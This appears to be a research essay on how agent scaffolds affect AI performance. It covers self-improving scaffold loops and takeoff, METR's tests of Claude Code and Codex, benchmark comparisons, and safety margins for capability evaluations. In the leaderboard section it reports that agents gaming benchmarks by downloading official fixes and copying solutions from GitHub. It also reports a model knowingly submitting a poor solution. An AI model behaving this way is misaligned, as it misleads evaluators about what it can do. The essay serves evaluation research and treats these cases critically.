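In a repeat of the experiment, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents no longer modified themselves. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, and the full system did better on both benchmarks. This comparison is the best evidence among these experiments for a real feedback loop. The archive also mattered, since a version that always built on its latest agent did worse than the full system.

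The improvements look familiar. The system learned to view part of a file instead of the whole, to replace a short piece of text, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. Engineers had already given SWE-agent a limited file view in 2024. The best agent performed about as well as the leading open-source agent that people had designed for SWE-bench, but not as well as the best closed ones.

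Much of the gain carried over to other models. With the final scaffold, o3-mini solved 33.0% of a larger set of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 23.0% with the starting scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 19.0% to 59.5%. Transfer between benchmarks was uneven. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot, but the latter scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

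In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), the coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, wrote scaffolds for other models. It could search a folder with the code, scores and full records of every earlier attempt, and in the most demanding setting it read a median of 82 files per round. A typical run tested about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds. One test could produce up to 10 million tokens of records, so a full run could produce hundreds of millions.

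On three text-classification tasks, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 48.6% accuracy with the best scaffold Meta-Harness found, compared with 40.9% with the best scaffold designed by people and 27.4% with no examples. The improvement over the human design came from predicting criminal charges and diagnosing diseases. On the third task, a chemistry problem, accuracy fell from 16% to 14%. In mathematics, a single scaffold improved results by an average of 4.7 points across five models that the search had not used. On command-line tasks, Meta-Harness produced a scaffold that outperformed every other reported scaffold for Claude Haiku 4.5.

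When Claude Code had the full records, its best scaffold for text classification reached 56.7%, compared with 41.3% when it had only the earlier code and scores. These figures are for the best scaffold from each search, so they aren't comparable with the test results above. The gap suggests that the model could work out why a scaffold had failed, and wasn't just making changes at random until one worked.

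In Meta-Harness, a stronger model designs the scaffold, so the process is not a closed loop of self-improvement. A company could use its best model to improve cheaper ones this way, but takeoff requires improving the best model itself. Self-Harness and the Darwin Gödel Machine come closer to that.

### How far the loop could go

For a given model and budget, some scaffold is the best possible one, so self-improvement can bring the system to that limit faster but can't raise it. Suppose a model solves 50% of a set of tasks now and would solve 70% with the best scaffold. If each round of improvement closes a fifth of the remaining gap, the scores after the first three rounds are 54%, 57% and 60%, and after ten rounds the score is about 68%. If self-improvement makes each round close half of the remaining gap instead, the score reaches about 68% in three rounds, but it still can't pass 70%.

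That ceiling is hard to estimate because a scaffold can contain any program. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, scaffolds written by a stronger model did much of the small model's work in ordinary code. But when a model improves its own scaffold, the same model has to write that code. Testing many versions can help it find a program that it couldn't have written in one attempt, but the ideas still have to come from the model. Jenny Zhang and colleagues accept that their system "is inherently limited by the capabilities of the underlying" model. They suggest that future versions could also rewrite the training code and so produce a better model. The loop would then include training, which takes time and chips.

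Better models seem to raise the limit on what scaffold improvement can achieve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the simple starting scaffold, but clearly better in the final one. Lee and colleagues think Meta-Harness only became practical around early 2026, when coding agents improved. A company could therefore alternate between improving the model and improving the scaffold, with each new model designing a better scaffold that helps build the next model. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) combines the two on a small scale by training an 8-billion-parameter model that also edits its own scaffold. This model performs about as well as Meta-Harness on text classification without help from an outside model. A loop that also trains the model could go much further than one that changes only the scaffold, but it can't run as fast.

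None of these experiments measures $r$. The Darwin Gödel Machine outperformed a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so there was some feedback from better agents to better changes. An explosion needs feedback strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Testing for that would require measuring how much more research an improved agent can do and how much harder the next improvement is to find. A rise in the SWE-bench score from 20% to 50% measures neither. Jenny Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether the system would have kept improving beyond 80 rounds. If gains level off while the model stays fixed, the result is a one-time gain rather than lasting faster growth.

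The system also rests on the assumption that an agent that gets better at fixing bugs gets better at improving itself. This is reasonable for a coding agent, whose scaffold is code, but it isn't guaranteed. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search with a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants instead of the agent's own score. The assumption is weaker still for AI research, because choosing a good research question is not much like fixing a bug.

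Some of the gains are probably specific to the tasks used in the search. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that the Darwin Gödel Machine used to choose among its agents, the score rose by 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark it rose by 16.5 points. The larger gain includes some luck and some fitting to those 50 tasks. Hangfan Zhang and colleagues likewise say that their edits may reflect failures specific to a benchmark. The transfer results show that some of the gains do carry over to other tasks, especially for the agent developed on SWE-bench.

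All three systems need a reliable score to decide which changes to keep. Programming tasks come with tests, and the classification tasks have known answers. *HERO* (2026) ran Meta-Harness on four sets of programming problems, and it also chose the final scaffold by its score, keeping the original if no candidate beat it. Without a good score, the loop would select scaffolds whose output merely looks good to the verifier. The need for a good score largely confines the loop to the parts of AI research with clear measures, which are the same parts on which developers can train a model directly.

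Testing also limits how fast the loop can run. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in two weeks, about one every four hours. Writing a change may take minutes, but finding out whether it helps means running the agent on many tasks, and the tasks in these benchmarks are fairly short. If a scaffold is meant to help with research projects that take an agent a week, each test takes at least a week. A laboratory can run many tests in parallel, but they use the same fixed stock of chips as the research itself. It could test on shorter tasks instead if success on them predicted success on long projects, but an agent that fixes bugs well in an hour may still fail at a week-long project.

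## How much a scaffold adds when the model is held fixed

How far scaffolds could bring takeoff forward depends on how much a model gains from replacing an ordinary scaffold with a better one. Claude Code and Codex are a natural test because Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of engineering into them. In February 2026, METR published a comparison of both with the plainer scaffolds it uses to measure time horizons.

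### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR's ReAct scaffold is the simple loop described earlier. At each step, Triframe calls the model once to suggest a strategy, several times in parallel to propose actions, and several more times to rate the proposals. It then carries out only the highest-rated action. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but its agent can start other agents to search code or plan the next steps. Both products have much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each product's maker tuned it for its own models, while METR has not tuned either of its scaffolds for one model family.

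METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. It estimated time horizons and compared them with a bootstrap, which resamples the results many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the horizon each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was probably somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR's earlier tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major gains from the companies' scaffolds either.

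Claude Code and Codex might have done better with more tokens. METR gave each model the same budget in both scaffolds, 8 million tokens per task for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off within that budget, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR did not report a similar check for GPT-5 in Codex.

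The transcripts suggest why the extra engineering didn't help. Programmers mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and correct the agent as it works, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, noticed at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, which allowed only a few queries to an unknown function, it used most of them in a script that did not print the answers. The METR researcher thinks some extra prompting, such as telling the agent not to give up early, could make both products moderately better at such tasks.

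The comparison was also slightly unfavourable to the products. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared each product with the better of its own two scaffolds for that model. METR also ran Codex with GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might be much better at using that scaffold. The researcher doubted that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon. At the rate that Redwood Research found, even a doubling would equal only about three months of progress.

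### Training against scaffolds in 2024

Aschenbrenner's figures for GPT-4 on METR's tasks combine the effect of METR's scaffolds with the effect of OpenAI's training. A 2024 METR study separates the two effects and compares them, using 195 fairly easy tasks such as programming puzzles, server repairs and questions that require a web search.

In the same basic scaffold, the GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, succeeded on 30%, a gain of 26 points before rounding. METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold. It added tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a reward model, a copy that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, to pick the best. The success rate rose to 38%, so post-training produced about three-quarters of the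 total rise. The extra 8 points were not statistically significant, and some of them may have come from training the reward model.

METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so a better prompt might have reduced the apparent effect of training. It kept some groups of tasks only if an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at least once, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. The results may also understate the possible gains, because METR left out many obvious techniques and had only limited access to fine-tuning. It expected substantial room for improvement remained.

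In the study, METR also ran GPT-4 in AutoGPT and in a version of ReAct from LangChain, a popular library for building agents. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold, although that scaffold had little more than a short prompt and tools for running commands and Python code.

### Comparisons that find small differences

Most of the later evidence comes from software repair, where interest in scaffolds goes back to SWE-agent. A group at Princeton University, many of whom had worked on creating SWE-bench, built SWE-agent in 2024 on the idea that a model needs an interface designed for it, much as a programmer needs an editor. GPT-4 Turbo scored 7 points higher with this interface than with a bare command line. Some of the developers later released mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that gives the model a single tool for shell commands and does not manage its context. Researchers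 now often use it as a baseline for comparing other scaffolds.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared mini-SWE-agent with Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. They also reran many of the combinations of model and scaffold unchanged to see how much scores vary by chance. They divided SWE-bench Verified into 45 hard tasks, which annotators had expected to take a programmer more than an hour, and 447 easier ones. Seven models attempted the hard tasks, and four of them also attempted the easier ones. The table gives the share of easier tasks that each model solved. Where a cell has two figures, the second comes from a rerun.

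| Scaffold | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7% | 78.2% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 95.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5%, 70.3% | 79.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 93.1% |
| OpenCode | 66.6% | 70.1% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 93.4% |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds on a single model, the data rule out a difference of more than 5 points. A single run can mislead, as it did with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In that model's first run, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In its second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

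Results on individual tasks show the same pattern. A typical pair of runs with the same model and scaffold had different outcomes on 13% of the hard tasks. The figure was also 13% when the scaffolds differed, but 26% when the models differed.

These figures set a limit on what a small test can detect. Only tasks whose outcome differs between two runs can show which scaffold is better, and 13% of 45 is about six tasks. If two scaffolds are equally good, the chance that all six tasks favour the same one is

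$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.03,$$

which is barely significant. If five of the six favour one scaffold, the chance of a result at least that lopsided is 0.22. By this standard, the five-task lead of OpenHands over Claude Code that Li and colleagues observed with Claude Opus 5 is weak evidence.

Liu and Han did find some real effects, but no scaffold was consistently better. Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other scaffolds. When a response from the model reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, and all but one failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, in two runs of each, but the lead almost disappeared on the easier tasks.

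Changes within one scaffold also made little difference. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, removed its shell, and tried a release from a year earlier. In each case, the number of the 45 hard tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. They also cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who found that 35 consecutive releases of one coding scaffold brought no significant gain on a fixed model and nearly doubled its token use.

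*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reported similar results from a smaller test. It ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands) on 50 command-line tasks, once each. With the same model, the pass rates of two scaffolds differed by 0 to 8 points, and the interval for the largest difference ran from 0 to 18. The counts of solved tasks in two of the paper's tables also differ from each other by up to two tasks, or 4 points, which makes the small differences between scaffolds even less certain.

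Vats and Golev's more striking result is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose for each solved task. Part of this gap is probably due to differences in how tokens were counted. With Qwen, Goose's total comes to only about 750 tokens per turn, which seems far too few for a coding agent that resends its growing record to the model each turn. Vats and Golev also list token accounting among the likely causes.

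Liu and Han's cost comparison is more reliable, because they applied one price list per model to each run's own token counts. For the same model and tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost from under 10% more than the cheapest to four times as much. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But mini-SWE-agent cost more with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because it took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and the longer history outweighed the savings from shorter instructions. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, without a detectable gain in the number solved.

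The differences were smaller still on a larger set of tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and the minimal scaffold Pi on 642 programming tasks, with one counted attempt per task for each model-scaffold combination. The best and worst scaffolds were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, which did badly in Pi. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between runs on the same task.

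The models solved so many of these tasks that a scaffold had little room to help. Kimi K3 solved 97.7% in OpenCode and 96.0% in Pi, which is about 15 failures compared with 26. On 51 tasks that Dan and colleagues selected for difficulty, Kimi K3 solved 45 in OpenCode and 41 in Pi, while Inkling solved 32 in OpenCode and 21 in Pi. A scaffold may therefore matter more on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, although 51 tasks are too few to measure this well.

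Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark that Liu and Han discuss, points the same way. With the model fixed, five scaffolds span 4.9 points, and with the scaffold fixed, twelve models span 16.8. Most of these results come from single runs. In one study of repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, the standard deviation was at least 1.5 points. With that much noise, five identical scaffolds would be expected to span about

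$$2.33 \times 1.5 \approx 3.5$$

points by chance, where 2.33 is the average range, in standard deviations, of five random draws from a normal distribution. Agents' Last Exam may have more or less noise than this, but much of its 4.9 points could be luck. The comparison with 16.8 points also somewhat exaggerates the importance of the model, because a group of twelve tends to have more extreme members than a group of five.

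### Comparisons that find large differences

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a much larger spread in *Harness-Bench*. They ran every pairing of eight models and six general-purpose scaffolds once on each of 106 tasks. In a typical task, the agent reads a policy document and a sales table, excludes returned goods, totals the revenue by region, and produces a data file and a Word memo with matching figures. Averaged over the eight models, the scaffold NanoBot scored 76.2 and OpenClaw 52.4, a difference of 23.8 points.

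Yilun Yao and colleagues measured this difference in a combined score, not in pass rates. They multiplied a task-completion score by a process score, for which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the agent's choice of tools, consistency and error handling. An agent that fails a task is also likely to get a low process score, so the multiplication can count the same problem twice. But the gap is still 21.6 points in the completion scores alone.

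*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose scaffolds on software repair. Liu and Han cite it for a span of 27.4 points between five scaffolds on one model. A revised version tests seven scaffolds on 350 bugs. With GLM 5.1, scores range from 62.9% for GenericAgent to 73.1% for Hermes Agent, a span of 10.2 points. With Qwen 3.6-flash, the same two scaffolds scored 38.5% and 62.8%, a gap of 24.3 points, so the revised results still show large differences.

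The same work includes an even larger gap that has little to do with how well an agent reasons. Zheng and colleagues connected OpenClaw to the benchmark in two ways, using GLM 5.1 both times. It solved 19.3% of the bugs with a bare adapter and 71.2% with a full adapter, each averaged over three runs.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, scores often vary at least as much between scaffolds as between leading models of similar ability. Some of its evidence comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs models in more than one scaffold. On a small subset of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in the HAL Generalist, a general-purpose agent. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, and o4-mini scored nearly 48 points lower in the HAL Generalist than in SWE-agent.

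On SWE-bench Pro, the predecessor of Dan and colleagues' benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the same standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points from a change of scaffold, scoring 45.9% in the standard one and 55.4% in Claude Code.

The theoretical part of the argument comes from Yunbei Zhang and colleagues, who compare the scaffold to a machine's controller and the model to the part it controls. The model receives all its context, including any information about its mistakes, through the scaffold. They conclude that a better model makes fewer errors but does not improve the response to them. Their account of what the model receives is convincing, but their conclusion is too strong. Once an error message is in the context, the model chooses the repair, and a better model can choose a better one. In the three-state model of a run, both the scaffold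 and the language model affect the probability of recovery.

Yunbei Zhang and colleagues also say that an experiment would refute their thesis if it varied both models and scaffolds on long tasks and found more variation between models than between scaffolds. Dan and colleagues' experiment comes close, since the model explained about nine times as much variation as the scaffold. The result isn't conclusive, because Inkling is clearly weaker than the other two models and most scores were near the maximum, but it shows that the thesis doesn't hold for every set of scaffolds that people use.

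### Why the results conflict

The most important difference between the two groups of studies is the quality of the worst scaffold. With the bare adapter in Claw-SWE-Bench, the evaluation program could not apply 69.1% of the submitted edits to the code. Only 19.3% of all submitted edits were correct, but that is about 62% of those that could be applied. With the full adapter, nearly all the edits could be applied, and about 72% were correct. So most of the 52-point difference between the adapters came from edits that could not be applied. The exact share is uncertain, since the edits that could be applied with the bare adapter may have been for easier bugs.

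Milder forms of this problem occur in many of the comparisons. Qwen3.8-27B failed some attempts because OpenCode didn't continue a response that had been cut off. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, 13 attempts failed because OpenCode or Pi used a different version of a program from the grader's. METR found that its scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and corrected those scores by hand. Researchers who don't read the transcripts can easily mistake such faults for differences in ability.

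A scaffold that fits its task or model poorly can have the same effect without any outright fault. SWE-agent was designed for software repair, while the HAL Generalist has to handle many kinds of work. The main reason for the 34-point gaps is more likely something in the generalist that hindered the model than a lack of specialised tools, because mini-SWE-agent has only a shell and keeps up with Claude Code. Poor fit probably also explains a result in *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office-style tasks in several languages. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, which OpenAI designed for its own models. Xu and colleagues' small Qwen model also struggled badly with Codex's unfamiliar tools before training.

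How much a model's score varies between scaffolds depends on which scaffolds and tasks a study includes, as well as on the model. GLM-5.1's scores varied by at most one point across four scaffolds on PolyWorkBench, but by ten points across seven scaffolds on Claw-SWE-Bench.

Chance explains some of the smaller gaps, but not the largest. Each average in Harness-Bench comes from 848 runs, far too many for noise to produce a difference of more than 20 points. The results in Claw-SWE-Bench are also too consistent to be chance. GenericAgent came last with GLM 5.1, more than 6 points behind the best human-designed scaffolds, and did even worse with Qwen.

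Unequal spending matters in some comparisons. For 350 bugs with GLM 5.1, GenericAgent cost $86 and solved 220 on average, while Hermes Agent cost $389 and solved 256, or about $8.50 for each additional solved bug. But more spending doesn't reliably produce a better result, since nanobot cost $525 and solved only 240. Meta-Harness automatically developed an improved version of GenericAgent that solved 230 for $190, more than twice the original's running cost, but it still solved fewer bugs than the five other scaffolds.

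In Harness-Bench, NanoBot scored higher than OpenClaw and used fewer tokens, so greater token use doesn't explain the gap. A scaffold can waste a lot of computation on text the model doesn't need. Vats and Golev cite Terminal-Bench 2.0 results in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in one scaffold and 52.1% in another that used 65 times as many input tokens.

The type of task could also account for the conflict. In Harness-Bench, 36.4% of failed runs violated the required output format, for example by leaving out rows or producing an invalid file. A scaffold that gets the model to check its output against the instructions could prevent many of these failures. The scaffolds differed most on data analysis, tasks with files and tools, and software engineering, and least on office communication. Since software engineering was among the tasks with the largest differences, the contrast between coding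 and other work doesn't explain the conflict by itself.

Liu and Han tested this explanation on two benchmarks outside software repair, using only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the data ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two scaffolds. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next. These results are weak evidence, from one model, that office work does not necessarily produce large differences between competent scaffolds.

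Comparisons on published leaderboards are also less reliable because some agents can look up the answers. The benchmarks use real bugs whose fixes are on the internet. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, agents based on DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix in 71% of attempts. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model copied official solutions on 351 tasks it had solved. When they blocked access to the code-sharing site GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks. If one scaffold allows web access and another doesn't, the first can score higher without making the model better at programming. Nobody has shown that this explains the gap between Claude Code and the standard scaffold on SWE-bench Pro, but leaderboard results can't rule it out.

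Leaderboards also differ in who ran the test and how. Guo and colleagues compared submissions to Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex. METR ran GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe itself, on other tasks, and found no advantage for Codex. The comparisons use different baselines, so Codex could be better than mini-SWE-agent and no better than Triframe. A scaffold's large lead over one plain scaffold is therefore weak evidence about the size of its lead over the best alternative.

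In controlled studies, once a model has a working loop and a shell, replacing its coding scaffold with another well-made one usually changes the score by less than 5 points, though in a few combinations the difference is 8 to 14 points. The best scaffold varies from model to model. Companies have strong reasons to find better general-purpose coding scaffolds, but on these benchmarks theirs have not pulled clearly ahead of a 100-line program. This counts against a large overhang in ordinary coding work, because companies would probably have found large gains if they were easy to get.

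These studies don't set an upper limit on what a scaffold could add. They test only existing designs, most of which make one attempt at each task with modest inference compute. None of the studies tests a scaffold that searches through thousands of candidates with a reliable verifier. The comparisons also leave out the gain from having a scaffold at all, which is very large for tasks that require opening files, because a model can't do that on its own.

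### What evaluators do about the gap that remains

Ranking models and finding out whether a model is dangerous require different tests. For a ranking, everyone should use the same scaffold, or researchers should test each model with each scaffold and publish all the results. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues accept either approach, and cite Epoch AI's recommendation of mini-SWE-agent for comparing models. But a shared scaffold will underestimate any model that it suits badly. To find out whether a model is dangerous, an evaluator should try several scaffolds and take the best result, after checking that the highest score isn't just luck.

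METR's 2026 comparison is an example of careful testing. The researcher looked for tasks on which a product did much worse than METR's own scaffold and read those transcripts for technical faults. An automatic scan flagged possible cheating, and the researcher reviewed those runs by hand. The researcher also plotted success against the number of tokens to see where a larger budget might help. METR expects to repeat such comparisons as new models appear. Liu and Han would also rerun the same model and scaffold, so that readers can compare the difference between two scaffolds with the difference between repeat runs.

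None of this finds abilities that no existing scaffold draws out. METR's example evaluation protocol therefore includes a safety margin, which means treating the model as more capable than its test results showed. The margin has to cover improvements the developer makes before the next evaluation and improvements by outsiders who misuse the model. It has the same purpose as the buffer Davidson and colleagues recommend.

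Suppose a developer requires strict protections for any agent that can complete ten-hour tasks, and a new model has a measured time horizon of four hours. If evaluators think a better scaffold could double that, they should treat the model as an eight-hour agent, which is still below the threshold. If they also expect further post-training to raise the horizon by another 50% before the next test, the estimate becomes twelve hours, and the developer should put the protections in place now. These numbers are invented, and the right multipliers are hard to estimate.

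In METR's 2024 results, OpenAI's post-training added 26 points to the GPT-4 base model, so a test of the base model would have needed a very large margin for later improvement. METR's own scaffold work added only 8 points to the version with good post-training. METR therefore recommends that evaluators test a model only after fine-tuning it to follow instructions and act as an agent. The later studies of coding scaffolds also suggest that a modest margin is enough for a different scaffold of the usual kind, as long as the evaluator's own scaffold works properly. They don't justify a small margin for a scaffold that uses vastly more inference compute.

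The margin must be larger if someone might steal the weights, because a thief can fine-tune the model as well as build a new scaffold. METR could use only OpenAI's restricted fine-tuning service and thought that full access to the weights might produce substantially stronger results. Comparisons between scaffolds don't measure the risk from fine-tuning, because they leave the weights unchanged.

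## Whether the gain shrinks as models improve

If stronger models gain less from a good scaffold than weaker ones do, the overhang shrinks as models improve. If they gain as much or more, each new model has an overhang of its own, and evaluators have to look for hidden ability again after every release. If training takes over what scaffolds add, the gains should shrink over time, at least on the kinds of task that developers train models to do. METR's null result doesn't settle the question, because its earlier tests with weaker models had found no major gains either.

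### Where stronger models gain less

Guo and colleagues collected published scores on SWE-bench Verified, and the scores for newer models vary less between scaffolds. GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 33.6% and 53.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 between 64.9% and 72.4%. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, which the survey groups together, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%. These figures exclude scores that companies reported for their own private scaffolds.

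The scores come from many sources with different reasoning settings and numbers of attempts, and Guo and colleagues warn against reading them as a controlled experiment. The range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet also depends heavily on one SWE-agent entry from June 2024. The other five scaffolds score between 49.0% and 53.6%, a range about as narrow as the one for Opus. The range may therefore have narrowed partly because the worst scaffolds on the list improved.

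Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Beyond the Model* by comparing the same scaffolds across models. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, OpenHands led mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with Claude Sonnet 4. They also ran mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode themselves, with five Qwen and five DeepSeek models, on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode's lead fell from 6.0 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. With DeepSeek, OpenCode helped the weakest model very little, helped the middle ones more, and led by only 0.6 points with the strongest. Hu and colleagues suggest that weak models can't use a complex scaffold and strong ones can solve many of the tasks without it.

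The Qwen result is less certain than it looks. A lead of 6.0 points is 18 tasks, and a lead of 2.7 is eight. If two runs differ on 13% of tasks, as repeat runs did in the tests by Liu and Han, the gap between two equally good scaffolds has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.13 \times 300} \approx 6.2 \text{ tasks},$$

or 2.1 points. The difference between two such gaps has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, and the observed fall was 3.3. The lead did narrow gradually across the five Qwen models, which is better evidence than the two end points alone.

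A more recent analysis, *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026), uses data from Ramp, a business software company. Ramp ran models on coding tasks both in their makers' scaffolds and in a generic one that offered only a shell. For 13 of these models, the analysis compares the change in score with the model's position on a general intelligence index. Models with a higher index score tended to lose less in the generic scaffold (p = 0.051), and the index accounted for 30% of the variation in the change. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra each lost 9.8 points, while Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4.

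micjm noticed the pattern in Ramp's chart and then tested it on the same data, so the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The comparison also mixes the strength of a model with the quality of its maker's scaffold. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have nearly the same index score, 42 and 41, but Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder 0.8.

Two results from outside software repair also suggest that scaffolds add less as models improve. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) tests agents on scientific research tasks. In its tests, using Claude Opus 4.7 raised success by 11.5 points in mini-SWE-agent but by only 6.1 in the more elaborate Claude Code. The best combination was Opus 4.7 in mini-SWE-agent, at 68.3%.

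*LongHarness Bench* (2026) compares scaffolds with direct answers on problems with very long inputs. With each model's best scaffold, the score rose from 9.5% to 42.5% for GLM-5.3, from 10% to 25% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 60% to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's average gain was modest, but its scores on some tasks changed greatly in both directions. With mini-SWE-agent, its score rose from 44% to 100% at finding an unusual memo and fell from 58% to 42% on a search problem with constraints.

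### Where stronger models gain as much or more

Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern on ProgramBench, a more open-ended programming benchmark. An agent gets a working program and must write a new one that behaves the same way, which can take tens of thousands of lines of code. OpenCode consistently helped only the newest models. On the full benchmark, it led mini-SWE-agent by 8.8 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 2.7 and 0.6 points on SWE-bench Pro. The benefit on GitTaskBench, a set of 54 varied tasks built around existing software projects, was also limited to models above a certain strength.

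Hu and colleagues added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to find out what helped. With Qwen3.7-Max, tools for reading and editing files added 4.6 points. Sub-agents that studied the original program, compared its behaviour with the copy's and reviewed the result added 5.9. Shortening the record lowered the score by 4.9 points, probably because it removed details the agent needed later.

The scaffold with all the parts also made agents explore more sensibly. When the task was to copy jq, a data-processing tool, the agent in plain mini-SWE-agent ran the original 133 times, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. With the added parts, the agent ran it 43 times, and its copy passed 68%. When the task was to copy the calendar program calcurse, the agent in plain mini-SWE-agent ran the original only three times before it started writing, and its copy passed 62% of the tests. With the added parts,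 the agent ran it 45 times, and its copy passed 75%.

Hu and colleagues suggest that developers have trained recent models on tasks like those in SWE-bench, which would reduce the need for a scaffold there. If that is right, the gain from a scaffold shrinks on tasks similar to the training tasks and reappears on new ones. A strong model then has no overhang left in bug fixing but may still have one in work its developers have not yet trained it on.

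Guo and colleagues' survey supports this contrast. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the range of scores across scaffolds did not narrow with newer models. It was 15.7 points for GPT-5, 13.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 18.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are again leaderboard entries from different teams, and a model with more entries will tend to have a wider range.

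In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted before collecting data that leading models would depend less on the scaffold. The study ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The prediction roughly held on the easier questions. Scores for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, varied by 23 points across scaffolds, while those for the three leading models varied by 4 to 13.

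On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 points between scaffolds, the largest gap for any model, after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. When those runs counted as failures, its gap was 14 points, smaller than Haiku's 20. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points, so Opus's large gap was not typical of leading models. Planning may not explain all of Opus's gain, because the plain scaffold used a web browser while the two that planned first used a search tool.

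*PolyWorkBench* compares two successive models from one company. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.0% in the scaffold Hermes and 79.7% in Claude Code, so users had little reason to prefer either. Opus 4.8 scored 80.5% in Hermes and 92.3% in Claude Code. A company that stayed with Hermes would have gained almost nothing from the new model, and switching to Claude Code would then have added nearly 12 points. A new overhang might look like this, although Claude Code was already on sale and the gain was not hidden.

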